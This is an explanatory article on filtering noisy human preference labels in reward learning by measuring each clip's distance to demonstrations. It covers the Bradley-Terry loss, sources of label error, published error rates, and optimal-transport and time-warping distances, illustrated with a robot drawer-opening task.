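# Filtering noisy human preference labels for reward learning by distance to demonstrations

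## How is a reward learned from comparisons, and what is a noisy label?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of it. For many tasks, nobody can write a good reward by hand. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses comparisons instead. A person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one, and a neural network learns from many such choices to score behaviour roughly as the person would. Some of the choices are wrong, and the network learns from those too. If a few recordings of the task done well also exist, one possible check is to measure how far each clip lies from them and use the two distances to decide whether to keep the person's choice. Several published systems come close to this kind of filter, though none seems to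 apply it in exactly this form to labels given by people.

The running example is a robot arm that has to open a drawer. This task, Drawer-Open, is standard in Meta-World, a collection of simulated manipulation problems, and *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) rates it as moderately difficult. At every time step the arm is in some state (where the gripper and handle are, and how far the drawer is open) and takes an action, which is a small movement command. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt. A *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory, 50 steps long in *TREND*'s experiments. A *demonstration* is a trajectory that someone supplies as an example of the task done well, for instance by steering the arm to the handle and pulling.

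Writing the reward by hand is awkward even here. If the arm gets reward for being near the handle, it may learn to hover there and never pull. If it gets reward only for a fully open drawer, it has almost nothing to learn from at the start. But a person watching two clips can usually tell which one is going better.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) turned this into a loop of three parallel processes. The agent acts and trains on the reward that a network predicts. The system picks pairs of segments from the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to a person. The network, called the *reward model*, adjusts to fit all the comparisons collected so far. Each answer is stored as a *preference label*, a record of which segment the person judged better. Segments lasted one to two seconds, contractors needed three to five seconds per answer,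 and between half an hour and five hours of human time was enough for most of the original tasks. More recently, *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a general reward model for robots on more than a million trajectories. It uses comparisons as one of its training signals, but constructs the pairs automatically, for example by playing part of a good video backwards, instead of asking annotators.

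### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

The reward model gives a number to each step. Adding these numbers over a segment gives the segment's total, R(A) for segment A and R(B) for segment B. To connect totals with human choices, nearly everyone uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = σ(R(A) − R(B))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at x = 0. Christiano and colleagues compare this model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other. Because only the difference in total reward matters, adding the same constant to the reward of every step doesn't change any prediction about two equally long segments.

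Suppose the gripper pulls the drawer out a little by its handle in segment A and bumps into the front of the cabinet in segment B. If the model gives A a total reward of 2 and B a total reward of 1, the gap is 1 and the predicted chance that a person picks A is σ(1), or about 73%. With a gap of 3, it would be about 95%.

Training minimises the *cross-entropy loss*, which for a single pair is the negative natural logarithm of the model's probability for the answer the person chose. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the same loss for pairs of chatbot answers. The table shows the loss for the drawer pair with the correct label "A" and with the label flipped to "B". The slope is the rate at which the loss changes as the gap R(A) − R(B) grows.

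| Gap R(A) − R(B) | Loss, correct label | Loss, flipped label | Slope, correct label | Slope, flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 1.313 | −0.27 | +0.73 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 3.049 | −0.05 | +0.95 |

The losses for gaps of 1 and 3 match those that *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) lists for language-model training. Gradient descent changes the model to lower the loss, so a negative slope widens the gap in A's favour, and a positive slope shrinks the gap and eventually reverses it. The correct label gives a slope of −σ(−gap) and the flipped label a slope of +σ(gap), so the flip reverses the gradient's sign. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method for training language models on comparisons without a separate reward model. In that method, too, the label multiplies each comparison's gradient by +1 or −1.

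The two slopes also differ in size. Their ratio is exp(gap), about 2.7 at a gap of 1 and about 20 at a gap of 3. Once the model orders a pair correctly and confidently, say with a gap of 3, correct labels barely change it, while one flipped label pushes it about as hard as twenty correct ones on similar pairs.

Random flips do less harm when the same pair is labeled many times. If a share e of the answers to one pair are flips, the average loss is lowest at a reward gap of log((1 − e)/e). That gap is 2.2 when a tenth of the answers are flips and 0.4 when four tenths are, so flips shrink the gap, but the order stays correct as long as fewer than half the answers are flips. If a pair has only one label, however, a large network can fit that label even if it is a flip.

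### Slips, near-ties and differences in goals

Strictly, a *noisy label* is a preference label that contradicts the ranking implied by the labeller's real goal. Much of the literature uses the term more loosely for any label that disagrees with some reference answer, whether the labeller made a mistake, found the two options nearly equal, or had a different goal.

In the simplest case, a slip, the person wants the drawer open, sees A open it, and presses the key for B. Slips can happen on easy pairs as well as hard ones, but the plain Bradley-Terry formula predicts an error rate that falls towards zero as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that human raters make errors at a constant rate however wide the gap. This replaces the predicted probability P with 0.9P + 0.05, so the loss on a flipped label can never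 exceed about 3. The slope of that loss drops from 0.95 to 0.44 at a gap of 3 and from nearly 1 to 0.04 at a gap of 6, so labels that strongly contradict the model have little effect on training, although the correction does not identify which labels are wrong.

Researchers often study labeling errors with a *scripted teacher*, a program that labels pairs from a known reward and adds deliberate errors. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) provides several, including one that flips a correct answer with probability 0.1 regardless of the pair. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on a simulated button-pressing task, a standard preference-based method succeeded 16% of the time with 10% of the labels flipped and 2.3% of the time with 15% flipped. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded every time.

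Near-ties are different. If both segments show the gripper drifting about a centimetre from the handle, one may be slightly better, but a person who picks the other has hardly made a mistake and might choose differently tomorrow. The Bradley-Terry model accounts for this, because it predicts close to 50% when the total rewards are close. Another of the teachers in *B-Pref* draws its answers from this model, with the rewards multiplied by a "rationality constant". At zero, the teacher picks either segment with equal probability, and as the constant grows, its answers approach perfect consistency. Most of this teacher's wrong answers are on pairs with close totals.

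A forced answer on a tie still has a slope of one half, so it moves the reward model in an arbitrary direction. One remedy is to let people decline to choose. Christiano and colleagues offered "equally good" and "unable to compare" as answers. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with a simulated four-legged walking robot, teachers who marked ties or skipped unhelpful pairs produced better agents than a perfect teacher who always named a winner. For language models, *PLC-DPO* (2026) separates tied pairs from mislabelled ones so that ties stop producing strong updates in either direction.

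Labels can also conflict because labellers want different things. One person may prefer an arm that yanks a drawer open in a second, while another prefers a slow pull because there are glasses in the drawer. Both report their preferences accurately, but their labels contradict each other. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, use this conflict between speed and safety to argue that a single "overall" label is often ambiguous, and they ask annotators to judge each quality separately. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, group users with similar preferences and fit one reward model per group, because a single shared policy often neglects minority preferences.

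It is hard to tell how common such differences are in robotics, because most experiments there assume a single goal. For chatbots, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets with several annotators per pair and found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. They attributed most of the disagreement to individual taste, some to vague requests, and relatively little to annotator error. Bradley-Terry models trained on these data nonetheless predicted a clear winner on divided pairs. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that standard preference learning aggregates the hidden differences by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many rivals the voters place below it. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) proposes reserving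 the word "noise" for disagreement that comes from mistakes or bad instructions and calling disagreement that comes from personal beliefs "signal", which seems the right division.

A labeller can also disagree with the benchmark reward that researchers use to grade the labels. *Preference Transformer* (2023) shows a maze task in which the person chose correctly because they noticed which way the agent was heading, which the scripted reward did not capture. In two datasets of a robot hand turning a pen, human labels contradicted the benchmark reward in 60% and 55% of cases, according to *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026). The paper treats this as label noise, but people who pressed keys at random would contradict the reward only half the time. Carelessness alone is therefore a poor explanation, and some of those labellers were probably using different criteria from the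 reward.

Only the slip is plainly an error, and the person would take the answer back if they saw the clips again. On a near-tie, they might change their answer without having been wrong either time. Where goals differ, they would repeat the answer and defend it. The dataset doesn't distinguish these cases because it records only that the person chose B over A.

### What demonstrations add

The labels alone are not enough to determine which of them are correct. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* learns a weight for each comparison that marks it as reliable or reversed. If you swap all the weights in any solution and reverse the model's ranking of everything, the new solution fits the labels exactly as well. The method breaks this tie with a penalty for each label it treats as reversed, which assumes that most labels are right. That assumption is sensible, but it comes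 from outside the data, and demonstrations are another source of outside information.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known early attempt to combine the two. Its agents played nine Atari games without access to the score. For each game, the agent first learned to imitate three to nine recorded expert episodes, then improved using a reward model trained on comparisons. Most of the comparisons came from a program with access to the score. The paper combined the two methods because an agent that explores at random rarely does anything worth comparing, and because comparisons yield only a few hundred bits of information per hour of human time. Demonstrations helped with both problems. Comparisons alone produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that require long exploration. Across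 the experiments, adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

In a variant closer to the filter, Ibarz and colleagues paired each of the agent's early clips with a random demonstration clip and automatically labelled the demonstration as better, which added a thousand labels without human labelling. These labels helped in the three games where exploration is hard, but hurt in Breakout because the demonstrator never used the winning strategy of sending the ball behind the wall. Demonstrations in general also hurt performance in the racing game Enduro, where the expert averaged 641 points and agents trained without demonstrations reached about 1,600.

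In the same study, human annotators mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs, which did little damage in most games. But in Montezuma's Revenge, they also marked down clips in which the character died, which the game's score does not penalize, and the agent became passive. The annotators had labelled what they wanted, or thought they wanted, but a comparison with the score would have counted those labels as mistakes too.

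Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) observe in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* that most later work has kept the 2018 order of training on demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. Their method trains on both at once and treats every good demonstration as preferred to anything the agent does. Cao and colleagues learn a reward from demonstrations, keep it fixed, and use comparisons to train a correction to it. This raised success on the button task from 16% to 46.5% when a tenth of the labels were flipped. Huang and colleagues mix one to three demonstrations into the agent's training so that some of its data is free of label noise.

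In these methods the demonstrations supply extra training signal alongside the human labels, whereas the filter uses them to judge the labels. Suppose a person compares two segments from the drawer arm, neither of them a demonstration, and prefers B. Suppose also that A's states are close to those in the demonstrations and B's are far away, by some measure such as optimal transport, which matches the states of one trajectory to those of another with the smallest total distance. Ranking the segments by distance then puts A first, which contradicts the label. The person may have made a mistake, the pair may be nearly tied, the person may value something the demonstrator never did, or the distance may be a poor guide to this stage of the task. Whoever trains the reward model must still decide whether to trust the order given by this label, and by every other label in the dataset.

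## How often are human comparisons wrong, and on which pairs?

Published error rates for human comparisons range from about 5% to 60%. Ibarz and colleagues' Atari annotators were at the low end, mislabelling 5% to 10% of pairs. Researchers usually estimate the rate by counting how often people preferred the clip that earned less in a task with a known reward. This count includes slips, near-ties and differences between people's goals and the reward, so it measures disagreement with the reward, which is only partly error.

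### Paid workers judging Atari games

Paid online workers did much worse on the same kind of games. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which learns a reward from trajectories ranked from worst to best. An agent trained on that reward can outperform the best of them. For each of eight games, the researchers took 12 full episodes played by an agent at different points in its training. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, watched two episodes side by side, with a short description of the game's goal, and picked the better one or answered "Not Sure".

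Each of the 66 possible pairs received six answers, and the most common answer became the label. The researchers dropped a pair if the vote was tied or "Not Sure" won, which left 54 to 59 pairs per game. The table compares these labels with the true scores. It also compares an agent trained on these labels with one trained on the true ranking.

| Game | Majority labels correct | Best demonstration | Agent, true ranking | Agent, human labels |
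|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 88.1% | 32 | 221 | 253 |
| Space Invaders | 84.7% | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 |
| Seaquest | 80.4% | 600 | 747 | 655 |
| Pong | 79.6% | −6 | −2 | −13 |
| Hero | 77.6% | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Q*bert | 75.9% | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Enduro | 58.6% | 84 | 587 | 0.03 |

These are error rates after voting, which should have removed most independent mistakes. If every worker had been right 70% of the time, independently and on every pair, the majority would have been right on about 91% of the untied pairs. The average across the eight games was 76%, roughly what voting gives when each worker is right only 60% of the time. Brown and colleagues expected some workers to click at random and regard the labels as a worst case. Alternatively, many workers may have made the same mistake on the same pair, perhaps because the worse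 player looked busier, and collecting more votes doesn't correct a mistake that most workers share.

The error rate is also a poor guide to how much wrong labels hurt the agent's performance. In Beam Rider, 34 labels were right and 20 wrong, and the agent did as well as with the true ranking. In Enduro, 34 were right and 24 wrong, and the agent scored almost nothing. Four extra errors are unlikely to explain this difference on their own. Enduro was also harder to learn from, since training on short clips failed there even with the true ranking. It may also matter which pairs the workers got wrong, but the accuracy figures don't identify them.

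### Labels that contradict the reward more than half the time

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* reports the highest figures, 60% for the pen-human dataset and 55% for pen-cloned. Both datasets are from the Adroit benchmark and involve a robot hand turning a pen.

Near-ties are probably common here. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) reports that Adroit trajectories come from a human operator or an expert-level policy, so two segments will often both show competent turning. But near-ties, like random clicking, can't push the true error rate above 50%, because a person who guesses on every near-tie still agrees with the reward half the time.

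The remaining explanations are chance and a systematic difference in criteria, and which is more likely depends on the number of labels. With 100 labels, coin flips would give at least 60% contradictions about 3% of the time and at least 55% about 18% of the time. With 1,000 labels, they would give at least 55% only about 0.1% of the time. If the excess over 50% isn't due to chance, people were favoring something that the benchmark scores low. They might have preferred a segment in which the fingers get a better hold on the pen before the next turn, while the reward measures only how close the pen is to its target at each moment.

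The method in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* scored well on the benchmark when trained on these labels, even though most of them may point the wrong way. It scored 70 on pen-human and 89 on pen-cloned, while LiRE, an earlier method, scored 4.5 and 14.4. These scores don't prove that the labels were good, because both methods learned offline, from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. Zhou and Biyik point out that offline learning on expert recordings largely ignores the reward and copies the behaviour. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* concludes that label quality is the main limit on its Adroit results, because flipping close to half of the labels in a separate walking task hurt every method tested. That experiment shows the effect of random errors, but not that the Adroit labels contain them.

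### Crowdsourced labels for running robots

The annotation platform Uni-RLHF has a large public set of human labels for the standard locomotion tasks, in which simulated bodies such as a two-legged walker learn to run. Two papers from 2026 found these labels hard to fit, but neither measured how many are wrong.

Zhou and Biyik trained five kinds of reward model on crowdsourced labels for 12 tasks, including locomotion, mazes and the robot hand. None predicted held-out human choices well. Choosing the most informative questions gave no advantage over asking at random, although it had helped several methods when a program supplied the labels. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the labels combine the preferences of many people, which a model of a single annotator can't represent. That is plausible, but careless answers and frequent near-ties would also make the choices hard to predict, particularly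 from fewer than 70 labels per task.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *PrefMoE* that different annotators choose different winners for the same pair, and that the same annotator may answer differently on another day. They give no rate for either kind of conflict, and their evidence is indirect. They kept the total number of pairs fixed and drew the labels from 10, 25, 50 or 100 annotators. With 10 annotators, a single transformer reward model did about as well as their method, which blends four reward models. As the pool grew, the single model got much worse, while their method hardly changed. With 100 annotators, the single model's average locomotion score was 77.4, compared with 84.3 for their method.

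This is reasonable evidence that pooling labels from different people makes them less consistent. It is weaker evidence that the people want different things, because a larger pool may also include more careless annotators. The blending weights in *PrefMoE* depend on the trajectory and not on who labelled it, so the model can't predict different answers from two people who disagree about the same pair. Its advantage may come from applying different standards to different kinds of movement.

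### Scripted teachers and the 10% claim

Human errors are hard to separate from differences in taste, so most experiments use scripted teachers, whose real goal is known exactly. The most widely used set comes from the B-Pref benchmark by Lee and colleagues. The benchmark starts with a perfect teacher, which always picks the segment with the higher total reward, and changes one thing about it at a time.

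| Teacher | Rule | Where its wrong labels fall |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Picks A with probability σ(β(R(A) − R(B))), with β = 1 | Mostly on pairs with close totals |
| Short-sighted | Multiplies a step's reward by 0.9 for every step that follows it | On pairs where the better segment ends badly |
| Mistaken | Flips the correct answer with probability 0.1 | Evenly on all pairs |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if neither segment earns enough | Nowhere |
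| Indifferent | Answers "equal" if the totals are close | Nowhere |

For the last two teachers, the threshold is a tenth of the current agent's average return over a segment of that length, so it rises as the agent improves. In a 25-step Meta-World segment, the short-sighted teacher puts about 70% of the weight on the last ten steps, so it could prefer an arm that has only just reached the handle over one that pulled the drawer open early and then drifted away.

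The random teacher's error rate depends on the units of the reward. When two segments' total rewards differ by 0.5, it picks the worse segment 38% of the time. If the same task's rewards were ten times larger, the difference would be 5 and the error rate below 1%. Zhou and Biyik reduce this dependence by rescaling the totals first, and they use β = 7, which makes roughly 5% to 15% of the labels wrong on each task.

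Researchers studying noisy preferences often claim that 10% wrong labels are enough to cause a large loss of performance. This claim probably comes from Lee and colleagues' experiments with the mistaken teacher. They tested two algorithms on two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks, with ten runs each, and compared them with agents trained on the true reward. They report that both algorithms "often suffer from poor performance" with the mistaken and random teachers, but they plot the results by task and give no overall figure for the loss. Softening the labels, so that the chosen segment counts as 95% preferred instead of 100%, brought only marginal gains on a walking task.

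Later results vary widely. On Cao and colleagues' button-pressing task, flipping a tenth of the labels made a standard method fail most of the time. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, performance on a four-legged walker declined gradually up to 20% flips. Yuan and colleagues flipped labels on top of any errors the crowd had made. Each additional 10% of flips lowered scores by about 6.8 points for the single transformer, 3.4 for their blended model, and 2.5 for a method that filters suspicious labels. Scripted noise doesn't lower every score. Kim and Choi (*To Go Far, Go Together*, 2026) studied simulated users with different tastes and found that B-Pref noise reduced their method's satisfaction score from 0.51 to 0.39 on one running task but raised it from 0.32 to 0.34 on another, with three runs of each.

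Part of the variation comes from how the agent gets its data. Lee and colleagues' agents gather their own, so a bad reward model leads to bad behaviour, which then supplies the next comparisons for people to label. Offline agents work from a fixed dataset that may already contain good behaviour. Zhou and Biyik found that reward models with clearly different accuracy produced offline policies of similar quality, so offline scores can hide much of the harm done by bad labels. The 10% claim is therefore best read as a warning about agents that learn online from labels with evenly spread errors, not as an estimate of how often people are wrong.

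### Do errors cluster on close pairs?

People seem likely to err most on pairs that are hard to tell apart. The Bradley-Terry model implies this, and the random teacher is built to err this way. Suppose half of the drawer pairs have totals that differ by 0.5 and the other half have totals that differ by 3. The random teacher gets 38% of the close pairs wrong and 5% of the others, so almost nine in ten of its errors fall on close pairs. For the mistaken teacher, half of the errors would fall on close pairs.

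None of the human experiments described here plots errors against the gap in quality, so the evidence is indirect and mixed. Brown and colleagues' Atari results give little support to the idea that small differences in score are the main cause of errors. The best demonstration scored only 1.3 times the average in Q*bert but more than twice the average in Enduro, so Q*bert should have been the harder game to judge. Yet workers were right on 76% of Q*bert pairs and 59% of Enduro pairs. This comparison is crude, since the ratio is a poor guide to the typical gap between two episodes, and the games also differ in how easily a viewer can follow the score.

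Yuan and colleagues offer some support from Meta-World. Their filter for suspicious labels lowered success on three of five tasks compared with a similarly simple model without it. They think the filter removed ambiguous pairs near the boundary between two phases of a task, such as approaching an object and gripping it, rather than actual errors. But the losses were only two to three points, no larger than the variation between runs with the filter. Other evidence suggests that closeness doesn't explain every error. The annotators who marked down deaths in Montezuma's Revenge were applying a different standard, and some of the pen labellers probably were too. Someone with a different standard can contradict the reward even on pairs with a wide gap.

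How similar two clips look is also separate from how close they are in quality. Suppose the gripper closes on a drawer handle in one clip and a centimetre short of it in another. The clips look almost the same, so a viewer may easily miss the difference, but only the first can lead to an open drawer. In another pair, one arm may approach slowly from the left and the other quickly from above, yet both may be equally far from success. The Bradley-Terry model predicts errors only for the second pair, while a demonstration distance depends on how similar the states are. Tests of a filter therefore have to consider noise that depends on similarity separately.

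The harm done by wrong labels depends on which pairs they affect. Brown and colleagues added errors to a ranking of demonstrations by a one-legged hopping robot by repeatedly swapping neighbours, which mostly reverses pairs of similar quality. Their method, T-REX, tolerated about 15% wrong pairs. This fits the idea that errors on near-ties are relatively harmless, though they didn't run the same test with errors spread evenly over all pairs.

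Many systems ask people to compare the pairs on which their reward model is least certain. In Lee and colleagues' four-legged walking task, this strategy drew more "equal" answers from the indifferent teacher than random selection did, but it also produced better agents. People probably make more errors on pairs chosen this way than on random pairs, and the close pairs that cause those errors may be among the most useful in the dataset.

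## How is a trajectory's distance to a set of demonstrations measured?

Checking a person's choice against demonstrations requires a *demonstration distance*, a single number for how far a trajectory lies from the whole set. Matching steps by number works badly when two trajectories show the same movement at different speeds. *Optimal transport* ignores the step numbers and matches states so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to reshaping one pile of sand into another, where the work depends on how much sand moves and how far.

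### Matching states at the lowest cost

Suppose a gripper has to move along a line from position 0 to position 2. The demonstration visits positions 0, 1 and 2. Trajectory A visits 0, 1 and 1, so it stops short. Trajectory B visits 0, 0 and 0, so it never moves. Trajectory C visits 2, 1 and 0, which is the demonstration backwards.

The calculation starts by describing each state with a list of numbers, its *features*. Here the only feature is the position, while the drawer arm would need several. The next step is to compute a cost c_ij for matching step i of the trajectory with step j of the demonstration, usually the distance between their features. These costs form the *cost matrix*. For A it looks like this:

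| | Demonstration at 0 | Demonstration at 1 | Demonstration at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, step 1 (at 0) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A, step 2 (at 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, step 3 (at 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every time step then gets an equal weight. A trajectory with T steps puts 1/T on each, so that its weights add up to 1, and the demonstration does the same with its own number of steps. A *transport plan* lists how much weight p_ij moves from step i of the trajectory to step j of the demonstration. All the weight has to leave the trajectory, and every demonstration step has to receive exactly its share. Among the plans that satisfy this, the optimal one has the lowest total cost:

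total cost = sum over all i and j of p_ij × c_ij

For A, the best plan sends the 0 to the 0, one of the 1s to the 1, and the other 1 to the 2. Only the last match moves any weight. It moves a third of the weight a distance of 1, so the total is 1/3. B has to send a third of its weight to each of the three positions, over distances of 0, 1 and 2, which gives a total of 1. Transport therefore correctly ranks A ahead of B.

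C's distance is 0 because it visits the same positions as the demonstration, and the calculation allows its first step to match the demonstration's last. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a "bag of states", because the calculation records which states occurred but not when. An arm that pushes an open drawer shut could get nearly the same distance as one that pulls it open. A complete reversal can't happen if the drawer always starts closed, but a short segment could easily show the arm pushing the drawer back in.

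The equal weights also mean that transport compares the share of time spent in each state. Suppose one trajectory of 50 steps visits 0 and 1 and then stays at 2 for the remaining 48 steps, while another visits 0 and then stays at 1 for 49 steps. The first reaches the goal and the second stalls halfway, but the first is farther from the demonstration (0.94 versus 0.65) because the demonstration spends only a third of its time at the goal.

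Short segments cause a similar problem. The segment 0, 1 copies the first two steps of the demonstration exactly, yet its distance is 1/2, more than A's, because a third of the weight still has to reach position 2. This matters because preference labels usually compare segments. One remedy is partial transport, which moves only a set share of the weight. Another is to compare the segment with pieces of the demonstration. *FOCUS* (2026), a method for training robots from observations alone, samples K pieces of the demonstration and scores a short stretch of the agent's behaviour against each. Using only the closest piece would give both the segment 0, 1 and the segment 1, 2 a distance of zero, so the distance would no longer reflect how far the task had progressed.

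### The Sinkhorn approximation

The time needed to find the exact plan grows slightly faster than the cube of the number of steps. Marco Cuturi's *Sinkhorn Distances* (2013) made transport much cheaper by changing the problem slightly. The new version rewards plans that spread their weight over many matches:

minimise (sum of p_ij × c_ij) − ε × H(P), where H(P) = −sum of p_ij × log p_ij

H(P) is the *entropy* of the plan, which is highest when the weight is spread evenly, and ε sets how much spreading counts. As the textbook *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) explains, the solution always has the form p_ij = u_i × exp(−c_ij/ε) × v_j, with one multiplier per row and one per column. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the multipliers by repeated rescaling, which *A Review on Modern Computational Optimal Transport Methods* (2020) describes as renormalising the rows and columns in turn:

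1. Fill a table with the values exp(−c_ij/ε), so that cheap matches start with large entries.
2. Multiply each row by whatever number makes it add up to that step's weight.
3. Do the same for each column, which upsets the rows a little.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rows and columns are both close to their targets.

For A with ε = 1, the first row rescaling leaves columns that add up to 0.36, 0.47 and 0.17 instead of 0.33 each. The column rescaling then shrinks the middle column and nearly doubles the last. Each round takes time proportional to the square of the number of steps, and a GPU can process many trajectories at once.

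The choice of ε can change which trajectory is measured as closer to the demonstration. The table gives the transport cost of the regularised plan, without the entropy term. C always has the same cost as the demonstration.

| ε | A | B | C, or the demonstration itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Very large | 0.78 | 1 | 0.89 |

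At ε = 5, A is closer to the demonstration than the demonstration is to itself. When ε is very large, the plan matches each step of one trajectory equally with all steps of the other, so the cost is just the average distance between positions. That favours trajectories that stay near the middle. Zhu and colleagues recommend choosing ε on the same scale as typical costs. A much smaller ε makes the algorithm slow and numerically unstable, and a much larger one obscures the differences between good and bad matches.

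The *Sinkhorn divergence* corrects this bias by subtracting half of each trajectory's regularised transport cost to itself. With a very large ε, it gives 0 for the demonstration, 0.11 for A and 0.56 for B, which restores the right order. Zhu and colleagues note that many systems omit this correction. It seems worth including in a filter that compares two distances, because the bias differs between trajectories and doesn't cancel.

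### Restoring the order of events

*Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) changes optimal transport in two ways to deal with trajectories like C. It averages the cost over a few consecutive steps, three in the paper's illustration, instead of comparing single states, so a state matches well only if what follows also matches. It also masks the plan so that two states can be matched only if their step numbers differ by no more than a set window.

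In the line example, the mask alone is enough to separate C from the demonstration if the window is one step. C's first step can then no longer match the demonstration's last, so its distance rises from 0 to 4/3, while A stays at 1/3 and B at 1. A window of two steps allows every match in this example, so C's distance returns to 0.

Fu and colleagues trained agents on nine Meta-World tasks with two demonstrations per task. The average success rate was 61% with temporal transport, compared with 28% and 36% for two versions of plain transport. The mask assumes that the agent moves at about the same speed as the demonstrator, so Fu and colleagues also tested the method with sped-up demonstrations. On a task where the arm lifts a ball to a hoop, success fell from 94% at normal speed to 92% at double speed, 77% at triple speed and 44% at quadruple speed.

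*Dynamic time warping* takes the order of steps into account without assuming equal speeds. Sakoe and Chiba published it in 1978 for recognising spoken words, where speakers may hold the same vowel for different lengths of time. It finds the path through the cost matrix with the smallest total, starting at the top left corner, ending at the bottom right, and moving only down, right or diagonally. The path therefore matches the first steps to each other and the last steps to each other, and it never goes back in time. The entries along this path add up to 1 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C. The method also ranks the two 50-step trajectories correctly, giving 0 for the one that finishes early and 1 for the one that stalls.

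But a distance of 1 over 50 steps is a small penalty for failing. Any number of steps can match the same demonstration state, so a stalled trajectory is penalized only at the very end. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case in which a trajectory stuck partway gets the same score as one that finishes. It also shows that temporal transport can score a slow, incomplete attempt above a quick, successful one when the demonstration's timing is uneven. The paper's alternative, ORCA, estimates the probability that the agent has covered all the demonstration's states in the right order, however long each one took.

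Agents were trained with each of these measures on ten Meta-World tasks, using one video per task in which everything after the first fifth ran five to ten times too fast. Agents trained with ORCA earned 50% of the expert's return on average, compared with 11% for temporal transport, 4% for plain transport and 1% for time warping. These agents were trying to maximise the measure, so they would tend to exploit its flaws. A filter only ranks trajectories that already exist, and stalled attempts that look nearly perfect may be much rarer among them.

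Some methods combine the two approaches. *ReWeight* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates an alignment with a smoothed form of time warping, then increases the transport cost of matches far from that alignment. *ReGIL* (2026) warps only a short window of the agent's behaviour onto a single demonstration, and describes the choice between local matching and transport over the whole trajectory as a trade-off.

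### Turning several distances into one

The main ways to measure a trajectory's distance to several demonstrations are to take the smallest of its distances to the individual demonstrations, average those distances, or pool the states of all the demonstrations into one set and measure the distance to that set.

The choice matters most when the task can be done well in more than one way. Suppose a second demonstration goes the other way along the line, through 0, −1 and −2, and either end is acceptable. A trajectory that copies the first demonstration is at distance 0 from the first and 2 from the second. B, which never moves, is at distance 1 from both.

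| Rule | Exact copy of the first demonstration | B, which never moves |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |
| Pooled | 1 | 1 |

Averaging and pooling can't distinguish a perfect attempt from no attempt. Using the distance to the nearest demonstration can, but then one bad demonstration makes every trajectory that resembles it look good. Wang and colleagues compromise by averaging the five smallest distances. *Imitation learning with Sinkhorn Distances* (Papagiannis and Li, 2020) compares each trajectory with one demonstration picked at random, which keeps the computing time constant however many demonstrations there are. That can work in training, where the errors may average out over many trajectories, but in a filter, whether a label is kept would depend partly on which demonstration was picked.

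### Features and scaling

All these distances depend on the distance between individual states, which depends on how the features are scaled. Suppose the drawer demonstration ends with the gripper at the handle and the drawer open 20 cm. A successful attempt opens the drawer the full 20 cm and then moves the gripper 30 cm away. A failed attempt ends with the gripper at the handle and the drawer shut. The successful attempt ends 30 cm from the demonstration's final state, and the failed one ends 20 cm from it. If the gripper's position typically varies by 15 cm and the drawer's by 5 cm, dividing each feature by its typical variation changes these distances to 2 and 4, so the successful attempt is now closer.

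Many systems use the *cosine distance*, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of features. It compares the proportions of the numbers and ignores their overall size. That can help with features from a neural network, but the cosine distance would be useless in the line example, where positions 1 and 2 point in the same direction and so have a distance of 0.

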